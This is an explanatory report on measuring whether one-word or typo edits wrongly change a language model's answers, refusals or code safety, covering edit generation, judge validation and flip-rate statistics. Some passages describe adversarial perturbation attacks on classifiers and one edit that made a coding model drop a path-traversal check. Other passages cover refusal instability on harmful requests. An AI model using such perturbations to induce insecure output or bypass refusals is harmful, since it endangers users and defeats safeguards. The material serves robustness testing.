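# Detecting when a one-word edit wrongly changes a language model's response

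## What a one-word flip is

A small change in the wording of a prompt can change the text a large language model generates in response. A user who replaces "maximum" with "minimum" wants a different answer. But the answer may also change after a misspelling, a synonym or a dropped "the", even though the request still means the same thing. In this report, a flip is a change in the substance of the response, such as the answer to a question, whether the model refuses, or whether a piece of code is safe. A response that gives the same answer in different words is not a flip.

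In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) asked DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an older open coding model, for a Python function that unpacks a tar archive into a given folder. Before unpacking anything, the model's code checked that every file in the archive would land inside that folder. They then changed only one character in the instructions, replacing the comma after one "otherwise" with a capital V, so that the prompt read "otherwiseV if any error occurs". The new code checked only that the archive and the folder existed. This created a security hole, because an archive with an entry named ../../etc/passwd could write outside the folder. A human reader would hardly pause at the typo, and the same instructions repeat the point correctly two lines later.

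### The four cases and the two errors

An edit is meaning-preserving if it does not change the correct or appropriate response, and meaning-changing if it does. The model's response may change or stay the same under either kind of edit, which gives four cases.

| | Response stays the same | Response changes in substance |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning-preserving edit** | correct | unwanted flip |
| **Meaning-changing edit** | missed change | correct |

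The tar archive is an unwanted flip. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested for missed changes. The study took 50 exercises from the programming site LeetCode and swapped pivotal words, such as "max" for "min". Six of the leading models of mid-2025 wrote programs for the altered exercises, and the study ran those programs against the checks for the original exercises. A program that passed had solved the old problem. Only 54% failed, and the share that adapted to the edits is probably lower, since a program with an ordinary bug also fails the old checks. The 54% also covers prompts with several swaps, because the edits accumulated over as many as ten rounds.

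Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. A model that gave the same reply after every edit would have no unwanted flips, but it would miss every change that mattered. A low flip rate on harmless edits is therefore good only if the flip rate on edits that matter is high.

It is not always obvious which row of the table an edit belongs in. One LeetCode exercise asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is a run of non-space characters. Ismailov and Asanova changed "characters" to "phonemes", and all six models still split the string at the spaces. This could be a missed change, since phonemes are units of sound, or a sensible reading of a badly chosen word. A typo can also change the correct answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that a mistyped numeral is still a valid numeral. If 48 becomes 84 in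 an arithmetic problem, the model should give a new answer.

An unwanted flip can also improve the response. Some of the edits that Sternfeld and colleagues tried turned insecure code into secure code, though the edits did more harm than good overall. These improvements still count as unwanted flips because the code's security depended on something unrelated to the request.

### Accidents and attacks

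Some edits are incidental, such as a typo, a regional spelling, or a synonym that another user would have chosen. Others are adversarial, meaning that someone searched for an edit that causes a flip. Flip rates for the two kinds are not comparable. Zhu and colleagues pick words at random and corrupt a random character in each, so the loss of accuracy they measure is roughly what careless typing would cause on average, whereas an attack measures the worst case. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, discard every failed attack because they want to train a detector on successful ones, so the flip rate in their collection is 100% by construction.

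"OtherwiseV" is partly random and partly the result of a search. Sternfeld and colleagues drew the letter at random, and few typists would hit V when aiming for a comma. But they also tried 18 edits at each token of the prompt and printed this one because of its effect. Enough random testing amounts to a search, so a report that some harmless edit flips a prompt means little unless it also gives the number of edits that did not.

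Attacks have the longer history, and the first ones targeted text classifiers, models that assign one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. DeepWordBug (2018) finds the words that matter most to the classifier's decision and makes small changes to their spelling. TextFooler (2020) ranks words similarly, then tries synonyms until the label changes. BERT-Attack (2020) takes its replacements from BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words around it, so that they fit the sentence. Tuck and Verma give the example of replacing "awful" with "terrible" in "The film was severely awful." They report that such attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time.

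Also in 2020, two projects used small edits to test models rather than attack them. CheckList adapted the test suite from software engineering. Its invariance tests apply edits that should not change the predicted label and count the cases where it changes. Its directional tests apply edits that should move the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make the prediction more favourable. Contrast sets, from another group, consist of test items that experts have altered slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. Invariance tests therefore detect unwanted flips, while directional tests and contrast sets mostly detect cases where the prediction should have changed but did not.

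Generative models made both kinds of test harder to score because a free-form reply has no label to compare, so much of the work on them has used tasks with a checkable answer. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) ran 23 generative models on multiple-choice, reading and clinical questions before and after replacing words with synonyms, several at a time. One earlier study they review compared edits to characters, words, whole sentences and overall phrasing in a prompt's instructions, and found that the word-level edits had the largest effect.

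### How a prompt becomes a response

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding. These vectors pass through a series of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, called the hidden state, by mixing in information from other positions. In the usual design, a position's hidden state depends only on that position and earlier ones, so an edit can change hidden states only from that point on.

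From the last layer's hidden state at the final position, the model computes a score zᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and by convention a temperature of 0 means the software always picks the top one. At any higher temperature, the software samples, which means it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete.

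*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which deleting one word changed the most likely next token. At one point in a model's reasoning, the next token had a 14.4% probability of being "complete" and a 12.1% probability of being "significant". Deleting an earlier "and" lowered the probability of "complete" to 8.5% and left that of "significant" unchanged, which made "significant" the most likely token. At temperature 0, the model would always write "complete" with the "and" and "significant" without it.

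When a model samples, a different response after an edit may be due to chance. If the quoted probabilities are those at temperature 1, the unedited text yields "significant" in about one run out of eight. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds of "complete" against "significant" only from 1.19 to 1.42. Sternfeld and colleagues avoided most of this randomness by using temperature 0. They also ran each unedited prompt three times, and the test results disagreed in only 2 of 324 cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the tar archive example.

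A different token in the response is not necessarily a flip, because the model may still reach the same answer in other words. But every later token depends on the ones before it, so one early change can also change the reasoning that follows.

### What an edit does to the tokens

Typos tend to split words into pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", a single token, whose misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", neither of which has much to do with youth. The pieces can also be rare. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), an extra "s" turns "assembly", one token, into "ass" and "sembly", and a model may have had very little training on a token like "sembly". *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that those that keep words whole tended to be more vulnerable to typos such as "doctro",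 because one wrong letter replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar fragments, whereas smaller pieces more often stay intact.

Swapping a word for its synonym usually replaces one familiar token with another and leaves the neighbouring tokens unchanged. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) gives the example of "What is the largest city?" and "What is the biggest city?" An answer can flip even when the number of tokens stays the same. Tran (2026) observed this in *perturber*, a library of prompt edits, after swapping one word for another that people often confuse with it.

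New tokens are necessary for a flip, at least at temperature 0, since an identical sequence of tokens should give an identical response, but they are not sufficient. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost only about 3% on two Chinese tests when it received correctly spelled text tokenized character by character. Zhu and colleagues found something similar with misspelled text. They corrupted a tenth of the words in school mathematics problems and gave them to Llama-3.3-70B, which solved 95% of the clean versions. It solved 79% when they swapped adjacent letters. When they confused characters the way scanning software does, more of the tokens broke up, yet the model still solved 91%. They attribute the smaller drop to scanning errors leaving pieces that follow familiar patterns.

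### Three things called "embedding"

The literature uses "embedding" for three different vectors, and a claim that holds for one of them may fail for another.

A token embedding is a vector stored in a table, so the token "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Sternfeld and colleagues used token embeddings to choose replacements, picking at random from the ten tokens whose embeddings were closest to the original's.

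A hidden state depends on context, so "bank" has a different one in each of the two sentences. Its hidden state also differs from layer to layer. The hidden state at the last token of a prompt is particularly interesting because information from the whole prompt can reach it and the model computes it before producing any output.

The third kind comes from a text-embedding model, a separate model that turns a whole text into one vector so that texts can be compared. Ismailov and Asanova used one, Sentence-BERT, to measure how much a model's written explanations changed as they altered the exercise. Such a vector describes the text and contains no direct information about what happens inside the model that has to answer. The distinction is less clear when researchers build a vector for a whole text from the hidden states of the model under test, as Tuck and Verma do by averaging those of the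 final layer over all ordinary tokens.

The usual way to compare two vectors a and b of any of these kinds is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) both have length 5. Multiplying their matching entries and adding gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and dividing by the product of their lengths gives a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.04. Only direction matters, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of exactly 1, although one is twice as long as the other. Vectors used in practice have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the distance produced by a single word can be small. When Tuck and Verma masked one word at a time in reviews and news items, their averaged vector moved by an average cosine distance of 0.01 to 0.03.

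An embedding shift is the distance between a model's internal vectors for the original prompt and for the edited one.

### The cost of running every edit

The direct way to find flips is to run every edited prompt and compare the responses, but this quickly takes a lot of computation. The prompts of Sternfeld and colleagues averaged between 100 and 146 tokens, depending on the model and the programming language. At 18 edits per token, a single task produces between 1,800 and 2,600 programs, which all have to be tested. With sampling, every prompt needs several runs. Tracing the influence of each word inside a model's reasoning takes even more computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. By the method of Jiang and colleagues, 1,000 words of reasoning would take about 500,000 evaluations. An internal signal would take far less computation, since comparing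 the hidden states of two prompts requires only one pass through the model for each and no generation. It could also give a warning before the model has written any code. However, it requires access to the hidden states, which companies with closed models generally do not offer. Zhu and colleagues, for example, could test GPT-5.4 only by its answers.

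## Choosing the edits and checking that the meaning is unchanged

A test for unwanted flips has to exclude edits that change the correct response. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies many kinds of edit to popular benchmarks and treats an edit as preserving the meaning if the question keeps its official answer and still contains the information needed to reach it. Edits that meet this criterion may still leave the question clumsy or misspelled.

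### Kinds of edit

The smallest edit is a doubled space, which a rule inserts at a random word boundary. The words stay the same, so any flip must come from the different tokens. The edit nearly always preserves the meaning of prose, but it can change the meaning where spacing matters, as in Python code or a question about the number of characters in a string.

A keyboard typo drops, doubles, swaps or replaces a letter, and tests whether the model can recover the intended word from unfamiliar pieces. Rules can generate typos too, but the result may be a different word. For example, swapping the first two letters of "unclear" gives "nuclear". Romanou and colleagues do not let their typo generator change equations. Code needs similar protection, because when they split words in programming exercises, models copied the errors into their answers and wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe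 r)", which cannot run. Studies also vary a lot in how much noise they add. The default typo setting in *Brittlebench* gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of a single typo.

A confusable word is a real word that people often write by mistake, such as "their" for "there". A program can choose edits from a list of such pairs. The wrong word is usually as familiar as the right one, so the model has to use the context to detect the mistake. Sometimes the wrong word also makes sense, though. For example, changing "20% off $50" to "20% of $50" changes the correct answer from $40 to $10.

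Synonyms are harder to generate because most words have several senses. WordNet, a database of English words, lists synonyms separately for each sense. In the review "I highly recommend it", the word "recommend" could become "commend", which shares its sense, but not "urge", which is a synonym only in another sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 replacements made by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet without regard to sense. Only 20% matched the sense of the original word, and 75% belonged to a different sense. The replacements came from successful attacks, where bad swaps are probably over-represented, since a swap that changes the meaning is more likely to change the label. Still, other methods did no better. The 30 nearest words in a table of word vectors included, on average, far less than one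 synonym in the right sense, and so did BERT's top 30 predictions for the word. BERT's predictions occasionally included antonyms.

Tran's library, *perturber*, chooses WordNet synonyms that match the word's sense in context. A language model can also propose the replacement. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) had a model return only the old phrase and the new one, and a program made the swap, so the model could not rewrite anything else. However, a model may choose words that other models handle easily. Romanou and colleagues suggest this as one reason why GPT-4o's paraphrases did little harm to the performance of most models they tested.

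Swapping a name tests whether the answer depends on whom the prompt is about. A program can draw names from a list, but pronouns may have to change as well, so the edit often involves more than one word. A name can also identify a particular person, such as Marie Curie, and changing it can then change which facts apply. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, Klein had a model swap the person's first name, pronouns and gendered nouns. Two judge models both accepted 93% of these edits, judging that the occupation was the same and nothing else important had changed. But when a rule replaced terms for Muslim or LGBTQ people in online comments with terms for Christian or straight people, both judges accepted only 13% of the swaps, mostly because the new comment made a different claim.

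Changing a number's format, such as from 1000 to 1,000, gives the model different tokens for the same quantity. A simple rule is enough to make this edit, if it skips years, product codes and program code. The rule also has to fit the text's language, since 1,000 means one in German.

### Checking with people or with one model

Some researchers rely on their editing rules to preserve meaning. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), for example, reuses the original labels for its noisy texts without verifying each one. Small spelling and punctuation errors seldom change what a text is about, but skipping the check is riskier with larger edits. A filter that requires high cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the two versions takes little compute, but Chiang and Lee found that such filters let many invalid swaps through.

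Tran used one model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. It judged the meaning unchanged in every pair with formatting edits, but in 74% of pairs with word-level edits. The average was 67% across all the edits that the library classes as meaning-preserving, compared with 15% for edits that deliberately change the content. Tran also measured edit distance, roughly the share of characters that differ, because a judge's approval is weak evidence when the two texts are nearly identical. The check exposed two bugs in the library. All the pairs came from six original texts, so the percentages are not reliable rates for each kind of edit.

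Tran lists twelve flips on school science questions, three each for doubled spaces, typos, stretched letters and confusable words. The edits changed only the question, not the answer choices, and the judge rated every pair equivalent. Doubling two spaces in "Which statement concerning metals is correct?" moved a model's top choice from "Metals conduct electricity" to "Metals have a low melting point". A model switched its answer from wind to snow when asked "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" Some other examples are messier, such as "Whach deescribes oonly a physical change?", which has three misspelled words.

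The twelve examples were chosen because a right answer became wrong, so they do not give a flip rate. Over all 1,172 questions, average accuracy fell by 0.34 percentage points with doubled spaces, 0.85 with confusable words and 2.30 with typos. Accuracy does not reflect flips that cancel out, however. Confusable words changed about fifty answers (4%) on each model, with almost no net effect on the score.

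Romanou and colleagues had both GPT-5 and human experts check the four kinds of edit most likely to do damage: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 edited questions and found only five that had lost something essential, for example because the edit had split "greater than" or deleted an "of" between two quantities. Their figure that 99.8% of edits preserve the meaning comes from this check, and it is probably too high. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with one another on 89% of it. Where they disagreed, at least one of them must have seen a problem, so the experts raised objections to at least a tenth of the questions, compared with GPT-5's 0.2%.

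### When two judge models disagree

A second judge could catch the first one's mistakes. Klein used two judges in a study of probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's hidden states. To make neutral edits as a baseline, Klein replaced unimportant words with synonyms. The judges, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model, saw the original and edited texts in random order, without being told which was edited. To pass, an edit had to keep the relevant properties of the text, make no other major change and not make the text less fluent.

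The usual measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each judge accepted edits at its own rate but at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. For 158 neutral edits to restaurant reviews, gpt-oss accepted 92%, the Qwen judge accepted 46%, and both accepted 44%. It follows that both rejected 6%, so pₒ = 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.50. By chance they would agree on 0.92 × 0.46 + 0.08 × 0.54 = 0.47. Kappa is therefore about 0.03/0.53, or 0.06. (Klein reports 0.07, from the unrounded counts.)

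Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.55 across all the types of text and edit in the study, and it never exceeded 0.39 for the neutral synonyms.

These low kappa values exaggerate how much the judges disagreed about meaning. In the restaurant example, kappa could not have exceeded 0.14 even if gpt-oss had accepted every edit that the Qwen judge accepted, because one judge accepted twice as many edits as the other. Most of the disagreement was also about style. The Qwen judge found a loss of fluency in 51% of the edits and a change in the reviewer's opinion of the service in only 9%. Models can do better when asked only whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people reached a kappa of 0.63 with each other, and a judge model reached 0.68 and 0.64 with them.

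Requiring both judges to accept an edit makes the test set cleaner but much smaller. Klein tested this on 529 edits to restaurant reviews that should have changed the reviewer's opinion of either the food or the service. Crowd workers had already labelled the texts, and by their majority vote 17% of the edits had failed. The two judges together rejected 84% of the failed edits, which raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%, but they also rejected half of the correct ones. If edits meant to preserve meaning behaved similarly, 6% of the accepted edits would still change the meaning. The model could be right to change its response to those edits, so a measured flip rate of 6% could in principle include no errors.

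The second judge helps most with subtle errors. Klein took edits to product reviews that both judges had accepted and planted a known mistake in each. Edits that now reversed an opinion seldom passed either judge. When the mistake made an opinion stronger or weaker, gpt-oss alone accepted 58–68% of the edits, while both judges accepted at most 18%.

Losing half of the good edits matters only if the loss is not random. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) found that validation by language models tended to remove harder items from grammar tests. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, and a model should give the more acceptable sentence the higher probability. They had three models validate pairs that many native speakers had already judged. The ten models under test scored 19 percentage points lower on pairs that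 the speakers supported but the validators rejected than on pairs that passed. Removing all the flagged pairs raised their scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs did not change them. The validators also missed real problems. When choosing the better sentence in each English pair, they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose label the speakers did not support, compared with 47% for a single human judge, although there were only 19 such pairs.

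If the bias in judging whether a sentence is acceptable also applies to judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, a judge model will tend to discard the edits that cause flips, and the measured flip rate will be too low. Tang and Qu recommend sending rejected items to several human judges instead of deleting them. It also helps to report results with and without the filter. Klein did this and found that the probes most sensitive to irrelevant changes were largely the same either way.

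### Could some flips be legitimate?

Even a careful synonym arguably changes the correct response slightly. A traveller who asks for a "cheap" hotel may accept less comfort than one who asks for an "inexpensive" hotel. Spelling can matter too, since someone who writes "colour" is less likely to live in the United States, which affects what number they should call for an ambulance. People respond to such cues, so perhaps a model trained on human text should as well.

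Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same changed instructions. The two tasks were to rate how offensive a comment was and to name the emotion in a description of an event. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variants, with changes such as misspelled labels, reversed order or added definitions. Ten people answered for every combination of text and instruction, and each person saw only one version per task. The models answered 100 times at a temperature of 0.6. They then compared the distribution of answers under each variant with the distribution under the basic instruction, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

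The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This does not show that people are more sensitive, because ten answers vary more by chance than a hundred do. The differences between variants are more informative. The standard deviation of the divergences was 0.14 for models and only 0.03 for human annotators, so the models' answers depended much more on which change was made to the instruction.

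Still, eight of the 18 variants produced a statistically significant shift in people's answers. In the emotion task, the largest shift came from replacing the labels with near-synonyms, such as "grief" for "sadness" and "fury" for "anger", which supports the argument that near-synonyms can deserve different responses. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models, but their significance tests give mixed support for this. Misspelling almost all of the emotion labels shifted human answers, while misspelling "offensive" did not. Reversing the labels shifted the offensiveness ratings, but shuffling them had no significant effect on the emotion task.

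Only one variant shown to people was a one-word edit, which replaced "or" with "and" before the last label. It had no significant effect on people's answers and hardly changed the models' answers. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people change their answers after a harmless one-word edit. It also deliberately used subjective tasks. Human sensitivity to wording may excuse a model's flip in a rating or a recommendation, but not on a factual question such as whether snow is precipitation. For subjective tasks, a fair test would show both versions to enough people and count a model's flip as unwanted only where human answers don't change.

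### A worked example

One example question is "If a library orders 1000 books and shelves at least 40 a day, what is the greatest number of days the job can take?" The answer is 25.

| Edit | Correct answer afterwards | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shelves" → "shevles" | 25 | Keep | The typo is not another word, and the intended word is obvious. |
| "greatest" → "largest" | 25 | Keep | The two words mean the same when they describe a number. |
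| "orders" → "commands" | 25 | Keep as noise, not as a synonym | "Commands" matches a different sense of "orders". |
| "1000" → "1.000" | 25, or 1 | Reject | In English, 1.000 books is one book. "1,000" would be fine. |
| "least" → "most" | Unclear | Reject | The library could now shelve one book a day, or none on some days. |

"Commands" passes the *Brittlebench* test because the answer is still 25, but a judge that also checks fluency would probably reject it. If the edit flips the model's answer, the flip is unwanted, but it does not show that the model is sensitive to synonyms. BERT can introduce errors such as replacing "least" with "most", because both words fit equally well after "at".

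### Control edits

The first control is to run the unchanged prompt again, which shows how often the response changes by chance. Tran's library includes a setting for this purpose that returns the text unedited.

Tests of one particular kind of edit also need neutral edits of the same size for comparison. For example, if the test is whether changing a name affects a model's hiring advice, replacing an unimportant word with a synonym would show how much the advice changes after any edit of that size. Klein notes that the neutral synonyms were smaller changes than the human rewrites of restaurant reviews, which makes them a weak baseline for those reviews.

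The judges need testing too, since a judge that approves everything would miss the edits that change the meaning. One way is to plant errors, as Romanou and colleagues did when they mixed deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, into the ones their human annotators rated. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judge models with edits that should reverse a verdict and with paraphrases and layout changes that should not.

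The most important controls are matched edits that change the meaning, because they reveal when the model misses such a change. Each harmless edit should have a partner that changes the same word and gives the question a new, definite answer. In the library question, the harmless edit replaces "greatest" with "largest", and its partner replaces "greatest" with "smallest". The partner changes the answer to 1, since the staff could shelve all the books on the first day. Similarly, the edit from "1000" to "1,000" is paired with one from "1000" to "2000", which makes the answer 50. Changing "least" to "most" would not work as a control because it leaves no single right answer.

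Writing good sentence pairs takes time. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) tests text-embedding models on sentences with one word replaced, by a synonym in one version and an antonym in another. The new word had to fit the context, the synonym had to match the original sense, and neighbouring words such as prepositions sometimes had to change too. The researchers judged that no automatic process could do this, and spent 72 hours doing it by hand with four online dictionaries. A current language model could draft such pairs much faster, but someone would still have to check the new answers.

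## Deciding whether the response has flipped

A test for flips runs the original and edited prompts and compares the two responses. The comparison has to ignore differences in wording and separate the effect of the edit from the variation between runs of the same prompt.

### Comparing two responses

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to compare because, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out, each answer is a single letter. If the options change order between runs, the comparison should use the text of the chosen option instead. A model that picks A in every order is choosing a different option each time, so *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts it as flipping.

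Finding the letter is harder when the model also writes an explanation. In an example from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), gpt-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9, and two of its responses began with "A. 19". In one, the model then worked out that the sum was 20 and ended on option H, which is correct, while in the other it stayed with 19. A program that reads the first letter would find no flip. Zhang and colleagues instead use a grading model to extract each response's final option.

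Crude scoring can also create flips. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve phrasings of the instructions. When they scored Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions by comparing the probabilities it gave to the listed options, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the phrasings was 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a judge model scored the written answers instead. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. This is true of average accuracy, but individual answers still changed with the phrasing. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and on 27% of the questions the model was right under some phrasings and wrong under others.

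Comparing numerical answers requires a rule for equality, since 5, 5.00 and "5 dollars" can all be the same answer. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, told models to put the final answer after a fixed marker so that a program could find it. But one of their edits changes "$5" to "5 dollars", and a model that copies the new format into its answer would fail a character-by-character comparison. For competition mathematics, Hua and colleagues used software that simplifies two expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The results were about as stable as those from a judge model.

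A judge model can grade each free-text response against a reference answer, or it can read both responses and decide whether they agree. Grading misses a change from one wrong answer to another, while direct comparison catches it and needs no reference answer. A text-embedding model can also score how similar two responses are, but responses with a high score may still give different answers.

Detecting a flip to or from refusal requires sorting responses into categories. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sorted responses to harmful requests into refusal, partial help and full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B received each of 876 requests 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Based on one judge model's labels, 32% of the requests got more than one kind of response, compared with 27% based on another's. The two judges gave the same label to 89%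 of the responses that both had labeled, but their flip rates still differed by almost five points. A single judge can also be inconsistent. For a different model, Larsen attributes at least 9 of 81 flips at temperature 0 to the judge alone.

Code responses are compared by running both programs on the same tests. Two programs that look different count as the same response if they pass and fail the same tests, so the tests have to cover the property in question. Both versions of the tar function from Sternfeld and colleagues would pass a test that unpacks an ordinary archive, although only one of them is safe.

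### The flip rate and its variants

For N pairs of prompts, with answer yᵢ to the original and yᵢ′ to the edited version, the flip rate is

FR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ′]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) computes this separately for each strength of edit, so that heavy and light edits do not end up in one average.

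Other papers use the same name for different quantities. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after an edit, with these results:

| Before the edit | After the edit | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 70 |
| right | wrong | 8 |
| wrong | right | 6 |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | 4 |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | 12 |

The flip rate is 18%, although accuracy only falls from 78% to 76%. Han and colleagues count a flip only when a right answer becomes wrong:

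flip(q, q′) = 1[f(q) = a\*] · 1[f(q′) ≠ a\*]

Here f(q) is the model's answer to question q, and a\* is the correct answer. This gives a rate of 8%. *Are You Sure?* (2023), which studies what models do when a user questions their answer, divides by the number of answers that were right at first, which here gives 8/78, or 10%. It also reports a separate rate for answers that were wrong at first, which here is 10/22, or 45%.

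A one-sided rate measures harm by counting the right answers that turn wrong. If answers vary at random, some will turn wrong by chance, and this noise can look like harm because the rate leaves out the wrong answers that turn right. A two-sided rate counts both changes, but Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that it treats a model that corrects a mistake under pressure the same as one that gives up a correct answer. It is best to report the two directions separately.

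High accuracy limits how often a model can flip. If a model gives two different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed 2(1 − A), where A is the average accuracy over both versions. This is the two-version case of a bound that Ok and colleagues derive for reordered options. A model with 95% accuracy can flip on at most 10% of the questions, so its flip rate may be lower than a weaker model's just because it is more accurate.

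Some studies report the relative fall in the score, which is 1 minus the new score divided by the old one. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, argue that this works badly for harmless edits, because these often improve answers too. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875, the opposite change gives −7, and an original score of 0 gives either 0 or no value at all. They prefer Cohen's h:

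h = 2 arcsin √(new score) − 2 arcsin √(old score)

This is −1.57 for the fall and +1.57 for the rise.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, propose a measure for any number of prompt versions, called PromptSensiScore. For one question with a set P of versions, they compute

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / C(|P|, 2)

The sum runs over all pairs of versions, Y(p) is the score of the response to version p, between 0 and 1, and C(|P|, 2) is the number of pairs. PromptSensiScore is the average over all N questions:

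PSS = (1/N) Σₙ Sₙ

If each answer is either right or wrong, S is the share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. Zhuo and colleagues used 12 versions of each question, which make 66 pairs. A question with 11 right answers scores 11/66, or 0.17, and one with 6 scores 36/66, or 0.55, the maximum. With only an original and an edited prompt, PSS is the share of questions whose correctness changes. As a rule of thumb, Zhuo and colleagues call a model robust if its PSS is below 0.1.

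For classification tasks, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define two measures, sensitivity and consistency. They reword the instructions 30 times and average the model's predictions for a text x, which gives a probability p(c | x) for each of C possible labels. Sensitivity is the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

S(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x) / ln C

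Sensitivity is 0 if every rewording leads to the same label and 1 if the predictions are spread evenly over all the labels. For example, with six possible labels, if 27 rewordings lead to one label and 3 to another, sensitivity is 0.325/1.792, or 0.18. The calculation does not require the correct label.

Consistency compares two texts, x and x′, that have the same correct label:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c | x) − p(c | x′)|

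If all 30 rewordings put the second text under the first label, its consistency with the text in the example is 0.9. Consistency depends on more than the wording of the prompt. When Llama 3 70B sorted scientific papers into seven fields, its labels hardly changed with the wording (a sensitivity of 0.04), but it often gave different labels to papers from the same field (a consistency of 0.48).

### Why one run per prompt misleads

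With one run per prompt, all of these measures treat the response as if it were fixed. Suppose that a model samples its responses and gets a certain question right 60% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt differ in correctness if the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round. The probability of this is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

A test with one run per prompt would therefore show a change 48% of the time even with no edit. For a model that is right with probability p, the rate is 2p(1 − p), which is also the expected PSS without any rewording. A model that is right 95% of the time on every question would score 0.095 by chance alone, just under the 0.1 threshold.

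Subtracting the flip rate of an unedited rerun gives an imperfect measure of an edit's effect. An edit that lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to 30% raises the share of response pairs that differ in correctness only from 48% to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. An edit that raises the chance from 60% to 90% lowers that share to 42%. It is better to run each version many times and compare the shares of right answers.

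Even then, some apparent change remains. With 20 runs, the variance of the share of right answers is 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012. The variance of the difference between two such shares is twice that, 0.024, so its standard deviation is √0.024 = 0.155. The difference is roughly normally distributed around zero, and the average size of such a variable is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation:

0.155 × 0.80 ≈ 0.12

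Two sets of 20 runs of the same prompt therefore differ by about 12 percentage points on average, which is the noise floor for the question. Halving it takes 80 runs in each set, and reducing it to one point takes about 3,000. The average noise floor over a benchmark is usually much lower, because questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong have no such noise.

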